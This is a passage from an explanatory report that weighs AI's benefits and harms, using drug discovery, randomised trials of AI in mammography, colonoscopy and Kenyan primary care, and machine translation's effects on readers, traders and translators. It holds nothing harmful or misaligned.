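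Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill awaiting the FDA's decision, has far better evidence but is less clearly an AI drug. In two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 adults, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026). The figures were 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo, and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. Serious side effects were more common on zasocitinib (3%) than on apremilast (1.5%), AJMC (2026) reported.

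Patients can already take deucravacitinib, a pill that blocks the same protein, so the gain over placebo overstates what zasocitinib adds. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) discusses a trial that compared the two directly. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. That is a substantial improvement, with one more patient reaching clear skin for every four or five who take zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib.

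It is unclear how much of this to credit to AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule binds. Other researchers had already identified the target. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use", though some headlines will use it if the FDA approves zasocitinib in March.

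### The value of a drug that may never arrive

The expected value of a future drug is its chance of approval multiplied by the discounted health gains if it succeeds:

$$
\text{Expected value} = p \times \sum_{t=d}^{d+n-1} \frac{N \times h \times v}{(1+r)^t}
$$

Here $p$ is the chance of approval, $d$ is the year the drug arrives and $n$ is the number of years before something better replaces it. $N$ is the number of patients a year, $h$ is the extra health each patient gains over the best existing treatment, $v$ is the money value of a unit of health, and $r$ is the discount rate.

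Suppose a drug is about to enter Phase 1. If it succeeds, it will arrive in year 8 and treat 10,000 patients a year for 15 years. Each patient gains 0.2 of a year in full health. If a year in full health is worth £70,000, the gain is £140 million a year, or £2.1 billion in total. Discounting at the Green Book's 1.5% rate for health reduces this to £1.68 billion, and multiplying by the 6.7% chance of approval reduces it to £113 million. Raising the discount rate to 3.5% would lower the £1.68 billion only to £1.27 billion, so the chance of failure matters much more than the delay.

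How much of this value to credit to AI depends on what AI actually did:

| What AI did | AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| Found a drug that nobody else would have found | £113 million |
| Raised the Phase 1 success rate from 47.3% to 85% | £90 million |
| Raised the Phase 2 success rate from 28% to 40% | £48 million |
| Brought the same drug forward by two years | £16 million |

In the last row, the drug would otherwise have arrived in year 10 and would become obsolete at the same time either way, so patients gain only the benefits of years 8 and 9. This row fits the best evidence so far, which is that AI shortens the work before trials. Rentosertib might belong in the first row, because one of its lead investigators says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

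All four figures leave out the cost of research and trials, including trials of the fourteen or so drugs that fail for each one that regulators approve. They also don't show who deserves the credit. Without trials, no patient would get the drug, so the people who ran them could claim the same £113 million, and so could the chemists. Adding their claims to the AI's would count one health gain three times. But as with the shared laboratory's costs, someone deciding whether to pay for the AI doesn't need to divide the credit.

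### What AlphaFold has changed

AlphaFold's clearest measured effect is on the supply of protein structures. When Jumper and colleagues published AlphaFold 2 in 2021, researchers had worked out the structures of about 100,000 proteins by experiment, and each had taken months or years. DeepMind and its partners have since released predictions for more than 200 million. The predictions vary in reliability, but a biologist can now look up a protein's likely shape in minutes.

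The effect on patients is harder to find. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but not predict whether blocking the protein will help anyone, and most drugs fail in Phase 2 because it doesn't. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. IntuitionLabs found no sign that the company had tested a drug in people by the end of July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic, first expected trials by the end of 2025 and later by the end of 2026. Five years isn't unusually slow for a drug company, so the delay is weak evidence about whether AlphaFold is useful.

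Small savings on many projects can add up, though. If AlphaFold brought the drug in the example forward by one year, the expected gain would be about £8 million. For 100 such drugs it would be about £800 million, even though more than 90 of them would fail. But researchers would still have had predicted structures without AlphaFold. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, in the same month as the AlphaFold 2 paper. DeepMind deserves credit for making accurate predictions available sooner, perhaps by a few years.

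### Where language models take part

Chat assistants did not contribute to the two most advanced drugs. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and the FDA had given rentosertib a special status for rare-disease drugs by February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

Researchers now use LLM-based systems throughout the process to summarise papers about possible targets, write code to analyse experiments, compare patients' records with a trial's entry rules, and draft trial plans and documents for regulators. Google's AI co-scientist, built on its Gemini models, proposes hypotheses for biologists to test in the laboratory. Most of these uses save time, so their value should be calculated like the two-year gain in the table until there is evidence that they raise success rates. A drug that an LLM suggested in 2025 would normally still be in early development, so the lack of such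 drugs in Phase 3 isn't evidence against LLMs.

### Curing all diseases within a decade

In a 2025 television interview, Hassabis said that AI might help end all disease within about ten years. Current trial schedules make this very unlikely. Rentosertib's final trial alone should take about three years. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates that trials of a cancer drug take 10.8 years on average. If AI designed a perfect drug for every cancer tomorrow, trials at that pace would end in 2037. Some diseases also persist for reasons that better drugs don't address. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades and still kills more than a million people a year, mostly because treatment doesn't reach them in time.

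Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best reply in a 2024 essay. Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to tell whether they do anything. The statistics support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs roughly

$$
n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}
$$

patients in each group, where $\delta$ is the average effect and $\sigma$ is how much patients vary. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed by three-quarters. With an effect as large as zasocitinib's, which gave about 70% of patients clear or almost clear skin against 12% on placebo, a similar formula for percentages requires only about eight patients in each group.

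Takeda, which is developing zasocitinib, nevertheless enrolled 1,801 people. It needed many of them to compare the drug with apremilast and to look for harms. However well a drug works, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Trials of drugs for slow diseases also have to be long. A one-month trial can't show whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, or whether patients can safely take it for life.

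AI agents and automated laboratories could shorten many of the other steps. Robots can make and test molecules overnight, and agents can design the next experiment as soon as results arrive. Agents might also find eligible patients in days and prepare an application to regulators while the trial is still running. Even so, with a few months each for Phase 1 and Phase 2, a year for Phase 3 and a quick review, a drug would take about three years from its first human dose to approval. A decade would allow about three generations of drugs, each building on results from the one before. That could bring very many new treatments, especially if companies tested many drugs at the same time. They would not be enough for every disease, and patients willing to join trials would soon become scarce.

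Faster progress than that would require predictions about human biology reliable enough for regulators to accept in place of some trials. An early sign would be a clear rise in the Phase 2 success rate of AI-discovered drugs. Only eight had completed Phase 2 in the latest count, so it is too early to tell whether the rate has begun to rise.

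## Read a trial for benefit and harm together: AI in hospitals and clinics

A company that wants approval for a drug has to look for side effects in the same trials that test whether the drug works. Hospitals and clinics have begun to test AI this way, so a reader can compare its benefits and harms in the same patients. These trials cover predictive systems that look for tumours in images and generative systems that comment on a clinician's notes.

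### Absolute and relative effects

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new treatment and who gets the usual one. Before treatment, the groups therefore differ only by luck in age, health and everything else. The group given the usual treatment shows what would have happened without the new one.

A trial can report one result in several ways. If $p_0$ is the share of the usual-treatment group with some outcome and $p_1$ is the share of the new-treatment group, then

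$$
\text{relative change} = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_0}, \qquad \text{absolute change} = p_1-p_0, \qquad \text{number needed} = \frac{1}{|p_1-p_0|}
$$

The number needed to treat, or to screen, is how many people must get the new treatment or screening for one more of them to benefit. A drug that cuts a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 halves it, and so does a drug that cuts a risk from 20% to 10%. But the first must be given to 10,000 people to prevent one case, and the second to only ten.

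Advertisements can mislead by giving the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms. Suppose the first drug makes 1% of patients sick. It then makes 100 people sick for every case it prevents, but an advertisement could say it "halves the risk, with side effects in only 1%." Researchers also have to count harms in both groups, because patients on the usual treatment get headaches and false alarms too.

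Health economists combine benefits and harms using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. A year in a state that people rate as half as good counts as 0.5 QALYs.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening with AI. A predictive system sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and it helped the radiologists spot cancers. Swedish charities and public bodies paid for the trial.

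The main results look very different in relative and absolute terms. The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials.

| Per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | With AI | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 | +29% | +1.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 | −12% | −0.21 |
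| False alarms | 15 | 15 | None | None |

AI found one extra cancer for roughly every 700 women screened, with a confidence interval of about 400 to 2,200 women. False alarms cause anxiety and sometimes lead to unnecessary invasive procedures, but their rate was the same in both groups.

The best-known result is that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. These percentages, called sensitivity, follow from the first two rows. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number found later, before the next screening. With AI, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

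ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12% fall in cancers between screenings as an effect of AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the fall. The trial tested whether AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and AI passed narrowly. The fair conclusion is that AI didn't cause radiologists to miss many more cancers.

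That is still valuable because radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. This smaller workload is the trial's most certain benefit for a screening programme short of radiologists.

AI support also raised detection in two studies outside Sweden, though neither randomised women and the gains were smaller than in Sweden. In a Korean study, where a single radiologist read each mammogram, detection rose from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a rise from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women.

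### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman who has them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery, drugs and worry without benefit. No test can identify which cancers are harmless, so researchers have to compare the number of cancers found in each group.

If all 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had about 1.4 fewer cancers between screenings, but it had 0.21 fewer. The other 1.2 or so would have turned up later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Comparing how many cancers are found in each group at the next screening would help to distinguish these possibilities.

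Sensitivity can't settle the question, because finding a harmless cancer also raises it. If AI had found an extra 1.4 harmless cancers per 1,000 and prevented no cancers between screenings, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

The types of cancer offer some reassurance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found no gain in sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and raise the most concern about overdiagnosis. Between screenings, women in the AI group had 43 cancers of the more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the other group. This is encouraging, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be due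 to chance.

A break-even calculation shows how much overdiagnosis would be too much. Suppose, using invented values, that finding a dangerous cancer earlier gains a woman 0.5 QALYs on average and treating a harmless one loses her 0.2. The extra detections then do more good than harm if fewer than 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, are harmless. The results so far are consistent with a share as high as 85%, but the true share is probably much lower because many of these cancers would have appeared at the next screening.

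Nobody yet knows whether AI screening prevents deaths. If earlier treatment saved one in ten of the women whose cancers made up the extra cases found in the AI group, that would be about seven lives among 53,000 women. Chance could easily shift the number of breast cancer deaths by more than that, so even long follow-up of this trial may not give a clear answer.

### A harm that the comparison can hide

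During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021. The system was on some days and off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

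| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

With AI off, detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so about one in every 17 colonoscopies missed an adenoma it would previously have found.

A trial that started after the system arrived would compare only the last two rows and show a gain of 2.9 points from AI. But if using AI had made the doctors worse at detection without it, part of that gain would come from a worse control group. Detection with AI on was 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance.

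The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because its before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors or different patients could account for some of the decline. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which hardly changed the result, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy also stayed the same, so any harm to patients was probably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

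In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may be shifting their attention to tasks that AI doesn't do. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses.

Later evidence on deskilling is mostly reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and did no worse afterwards than at the start.

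The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided skill after AI was no longer in use, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a temporary loss of skill would fit both studies. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors also includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre. But an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

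A better comparison uses doctors who have never had the system. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health service. The study compared 42 centres that had the devices with 97 control centres, and detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. AI probably helps doctors find more adenomas, but a hospital that relies on it should check how its doctors perform when the system fails.

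### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a clinical officer fills in a patient's record, the tool reviews it and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

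*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The absolute effects were also large, because the physicians found so many errors. For every 13.9 visits with the tool, one fewer had a treatment error. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

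But the physicians judged only the clinicians' notes. The tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, and a well-documented visit can look better than an equally good one with sparse notes. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days later, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Penda reached only about 39% of patients for this follow-up. Visits in the AI group also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. OpenAI funded the study, helped write it, and chose the physicians who rated the records.

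The follow-up trial had more independent funding and a better outcome measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

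The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. The patients and the staff who telephoned them didn't know whose care had involved AI. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients treated with AI and 2.0% of those treated without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction of the difference probably changed because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI patients but 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not an effect this small.

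Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a Penda clinician, credited the tool with catching a baby's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. The story is compatible with the trial, because a few such catches among thousands of patients would barely change the average. But a collection of these stories would leave out the patients harmed by bad advice, whom a trial also counts.

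Agweyu and colleagues looked for those harms. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. There were 14 deaths and hospital admissions with AI and 17 without, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The tool costs so little to run that even a small benefit could justify it. The LLM cost $0.04 per patient, so if the estimate of 5 failures prevented per 1,000 patients is right, preventing one failure costs $8. Patients in the AI group also spent $0.15 less on antibiotics. These figures leave out the cost of building the tool, fitting it into the record system and training staff.

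A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, which was already old when the trial appeared in print, but it won't help much if clinicians ignore it. In the trial, clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

### Software that writes the notes

AI note-takers listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. Their makers say the tools save time, and most research has tested that claim rather than the effect on patients' health. Researchers at UCLA Health, a hospital group in Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two products or to neither. One product cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10%, and the other made no clear difference. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small Japanese trial in which doctors working with an LLM wrote better notes than doctors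 working alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency.

Saving time benefits doctors, but it helps patients only if doctors use the time to see more of them, listen better or make fewer mistakes through tiredness. The main risk falls on patients. If the software writes down the wrong dose and the doctor doesn't notice, the mistake may cause harm months later in another clinic. A trial that measures only minutes and doctors' wellbeing would miss both the benefit and the harm to patients. Better notes may not improve health either, since they did not clearly do so in the Kenyan results.

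In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) evaluated LLM feedback at two Nigerian clinics without relying only on notes. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after receiving the feedback. On-site physicians, who examined and treated the same patients, assessed the plans without knowing which were written with LLM feedback. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check.

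### What other fields can copy

Randomising the rollout of a tool takes little extra effort when an organisation can't give it to everyone at once. Penda did this by starting with half its clinicians. Cal Fire could have done the same in 2023 by drawing lots to choose which six command centres got smoke alerts first. Schools, farm advisers and offices could also decide in advance which harms to count, report absolute numbers, and test how people perform after the tool is turned off.

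Other parts of medical practice are harder to copy in other fields. The QALY works because both the benefits and the harms of screening are changes in health, while a school has to weigh test scores against loneliness or cheating. A general-purpose assistant has no single outcome to measure, and when someone uses one at home for emotional support, no clinic records what happens next. Even Agweyu and colleagues, who studied one tool in one clinic network, consider the choice of a main outcome for such a general technology an open question.

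A trial also measures harm only to the people in it, however good it is. Harm to other people, such as harm from pollution caused by generating the electricity that AI Consult uses, requires separate evidence.

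## Find who gains and who loses: machine translation

Machine translation, software that turns text or speech in one language into another, mostly helps one group of people and hurts another, whereas the women in a breast-screening trial face both the benefits and the harms of AI. A very large number of readers each gain a little from it while a small profession loses a lot, which reverses the usual pattern of concentrated benefits and diffuse harms. Net benefit merges these gains and losses into one number, so an analyst also has to work out how much each group gains or loses.

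Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). That is just under 1,000 words per user. Hardly any of those users would have hired a translator. Most would have guessed at the meaning or skipped the page, so the benefit is whatever reading the translation was worth to them. Professional translation of a year's output would cost $1.2 trillion at ten cents a word, a plausible rate, but that figure is a poor measure of the benefit.

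### What better translation did for trade

The best evidence of a gain comes from eBay. In 2014 it stopped using Bing Translator for item titles and introduced its own machine-learning system, starting with English and Spanish. Three experts judged the translations, and the share of Spanish titles they accepted rose from 82% to 90%.

Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, treated the switch as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some people and not others without any researcher arranging it. They compared how trade changed after the switch between countries where people could use the new system with how it changed elsewhere. The new system raised exports by 10.9%. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* adds that the effect grew by about 1% for each extra word in an item's title. That pattern supports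 their explanation because buyers have more to misunderstand in a longer title.

The 10.9% is a rise in sales, not in net benefit. If an item sells for $100, costs the seller $90 and is worth $110 to the buyer, the sale makes the two of them $20 better off. Some of the extra sales probably came at the expense of sellers closer to the buyer. But the comparison was with Bing Translator, so the study measures only the gain from a somewhat better system and leaves out the larger gain from having any translation. Brynjolfsson warned against expecting similar results elsewhere, because eBay's customers didn't have to change anything to benefit, while most uses of machine learning require a company to reorganise its work.

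### What it did to translators

In a 2025 study, the Oxford economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey examined 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translator as an app. They used local interest in Google Translate as a stand-in for its use, and found that translators' employment did worse where interest was higher. Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023, counting jobs that were never created rather than layoffs. Employers in the same areas also placed fewer adverts asking for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. So the losers include bilingual workers who aren't translators, some of whom are presumably migrants who gain from the software in other ways.

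Comparing places can mislead if they differ in other ways. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the software and affects translators' jobs only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation where the software should make no difference, so that any effect would expose a flaw in the method.

Bureau Works, which sells translation software, objects that large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts, so web searches by ordinary people don't measure demand. This criticism is fair, but random error in a measure usually shrinks an estimated effect and rarely creates one. A more serious problem is that translators can easily work for clients in other places. If a company in Ohio starts using Google Translate, the translator who loses the work may live in New York, and a comparison of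 local markets would miss that loss. The 28,000 figure is best read as a rough estimate.

Most of that period came before LLMs. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American jobs has since fallen almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the national average for the first time. Those figures cover only employees. The number of new translation projects for freelancers on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. A review, *AI and jobs* (2025), describes a study of freelancers from May 2022 to October 2023 in which translators completed fewer jobs and earned less after the release, while web developers fared better.

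Many agencies now have software produce the first draft and pay a translator to correct it, a job called post-editing. A Czech subtitle translator told the Financial Times that one agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 for post-editing. To earn as much per hour, the translator would have to work more than three times as fast. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called careful post-editing "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because the editor has to study both texts at once.

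Surveys from several countries suggest that AI is hurting many translators. In Sweden, 36% of translators in a union survey said AI had made it harder to find work, and 46% reported pressure on pay. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, found that 29% of 197 respondents were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI tools. Quebec's association has about 2,750 members, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

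AI is not the only reason translators have lost income. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four Chinese translators, reports that rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. But one translation company had already lost half its income in 2020, when the pandemic stopped conferences. Its owner now charges up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) similarly reports that the cheaper end of the market is under threat, while clients at the premium end still need skilled translators.

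That split may eventually harm clients too, because a hospital that wants an experienced medical translator in 2040 needs somebody to train one now. Beginners used to learn on the cheap jobs that software now does. In Quebec, 23 of the 48 translators who could supervise student placements said AI had made them less willing or unwilling to do so.

### From phrase tables to chat assistants

Machine translation has no clear dividing line between old AI and new AI. IBM demonstrated an early system in 1954. Google Translate began in 2006 as a statistical system that learned from large collections of bilingual text, and moved to neural networks in 2016. In 2017, researchers introduced the transformer, which they first tested on translation. Chat assistants now also translate. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* argues that translators' published work helped to train LLMs.

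The gains and losses from machine translation both began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. A system from 2014 raised eBay's exports, and American translators' pay, relative to the average, peaked around 2010. Someone who lists translation among the good, older uses of AI therefore has to count the harm those older systems did to translators. The decline that was already under way should also be subtracted from the harm blamed on ChatGPT.

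A critic of LLMs can still reasonably argue that they helped casual readers little but added a lot to translators' losses. Free translation services were already good enough for a tourist reading a menu, but LLMs may have made the output good enough for agencies to stop paying human translators. Testing this would require comparing LLMs with the systems they replaced, separately for each group.

### Mistakes that an average hides

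The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit, has used AI to translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Colliander reports that in a study of 119 of them, editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publishing it. Three-quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of those errors changed the meaning. If all the corrections were of similar length, about 1% of the text would have had the wrong meaning without an editor.

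That may be tolerable for an encyclopedia or an eBay title, but elsewhere one small error can outweigh everything the system got right. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, saw an AI translation that changed the symbol for "micro" to "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. In a 500-word leaflet with only that mistake, 99.8% of the words would be correct. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found a translation that turned a French phrase identifying a woman as Y's wife into a statement that she was marrying Y.

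Asylum claims are particularly vulnerable to this kind of error because officials often compare an applicant's written statement with their interview answers. If the software gets a date wrong or turns "I" into "we", the two accounts conflict and the applicant looks dishonest. The applicant can't read the translation, so they can't correct it.

Better average quality can make such errors more dangerous. Readers used to be able to tell from clumsy phrasing that something was wrong, but Bereuter says that today's output flows naturally and its errors are much harder to spot. A useful test for a hospital would therefore count dangerous errors separately and record how many a busy nurse notices.

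Translation systems also do worse in languages with little text to learn from. HKU Common Core's *Beyond Human vs Machine* (2025) describes students in Hong Kong and Australia who used chatbots to translate health information for speakers of minority languages. The results were often technically correct but offensive, with derogatory words for disabled children that an English-speaking health worker would have no way of noticing.

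### An interpreter, software or nothing

Whether a flawed translation helps or harms someone depends on what they would otherwise have had. ITI (2026), a British institute for translators and interpreters, reports that NHS England advises staff to use professional interpreters with healthcare expertise when there is a language barrier. ITI's members sell that service, but the advice is sensible. It doesn't help, though, when a patient arrives at three in the morning and no interpreter for their language is on call.

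Suppose that a serious misunderstanding occurs in 1% of consultations with an interpreter, 4% with software and 15% with neither, and that an interpreter is available for 80% of consultations. These numbers are invented. The hospital then has three possible policies:

| Policy | Serious misunderstandings |
|---|---|
| Interpreters when available, otherwise nothing | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8% |
| Interpreters when available, otherwise software | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6% |
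| Software for everyone | 4.0% |

The software more than halves the harm when it fills gaps in interpreter coverage, but slightly increases it when it replaces the interpreters. A hospital can start by using it to fill gaps and gradually move to replacing interpreters as its budget tightens.

In written translation, the usual alternative to raw machine output is machine output that a person has checked. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports that, according to industry figures, software alone does nearly 30% of translation jobs in China, about 40% combine software with post-editing, and 99.1% of professional translators use AI.

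### The distribution

Listing the groups side by side shows how uneven both the effects and the evidence are.

| Group | Likely alternative | Gain or loss for each person | Number of people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Mostly no translation | Small gain | Over a billion on Google Translate | Good on use, poor on value |
| Traders | An older system | Exports up 10.9% on the affected eBay routes | Unknown | Strong, but from one platform |
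| Migrants | An interpreter, a relative or nothing | Large gain or large loss, depending on the alternative | Many millions | Weak |
| Translators | Work at the old rates | Post-editing rates often down by half or more | About 28,000 missing US jobs; 6.9 million practitioners in China | Good on direction, weaker on size |
| Speakers of small languages | Often nothing | Modest gain, with some wrong or insulting text | Many millions | Very weak |
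| People harmed by errors in courts and hospitals | An interpreter or nothing | Rare but sometimes catastrophic loss | Unknown | Errors that translators happened to catch |

The evidence is worst for the groups with the most at stake, apart from translators. Unions and professional associations can survey translators, and eBay keeps sales records, but a patient who misunderstood a prescription may never learn that the translation was at fault.

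### Whether the winners could pay the losers

A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and hurts nobody, and machine translation isn't one. Cost-benefit analysis relies on a weaker standard, the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do compensate them.

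The subtitle agency used to pay the translator $200 for a 40-minute episode and now pays $60. The agency saves the $140 that the translator loses, so the pay cut alone is a transfer and adds nothing to net benefit. Society gains only if the work takes less time. Suppose the time falls from eight hours to five, and the translator can earn $15 an hour doing something else with the other three. The translator then recovers $45 and is $95 worse off, while the agency is $140 better off.

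The change passes the test, with a net benefit of $45. If the agency paid the translator $110 in compensation, both would be better off. But nothing obliges the agency to pay, so the translator bears the whole loss.

If Rawson is right about how hard careful post-editing is, the work may still take eight hours. The translator then loses $140, the agency gains $140, and no payment could leave both better off. Any drop in subtitle quality would make the net benefit negative. A company's savings on translation are therefore poor evidence of a gain to society. Cheap subtitles for programmes that nobody would otherwise have translated are better evidence, because viewers gain and no translator loses work.

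Defenders of the test say that governments can't compensate every loser from every change, and that over many changes most people gain more than they lose. Translators, for example, benefit from cheaper goods and better medicine. But this argument holds only if the losses are small or fall on different people each time, and a mid-career translator who loses half their income can't count on later gains to make up for it. Analysts can also give more weight to gains and losses for poorer people, but this doesn't compensate those who lose.

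Paying compensation would be difficult even if everyone agreed to it. Direct sales of machine translation were an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025, excluding general AI subscriptions. A 10% levy on them would raise $140 million, which would give each translation practitioner in China about $20 and leave nothing for those elsewhere. The levy would raise so little because most of the gain goes to people who use free services and to companies that pay less for translation. California has begun to look into severance pay for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but severance normally goes to employees, and many translators are freelancers.

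The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* reports a different demand from the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, which wants AI developers to obtain consent and pay for the work they use. That would be payment for an input, and the amount would depend on whose translations the developers used. A translator who had kept every client would have the same claim as one who had lost them all, while an interpreter who had never published a translation would get nothing.

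## Ask what general-purpose assistants deliver

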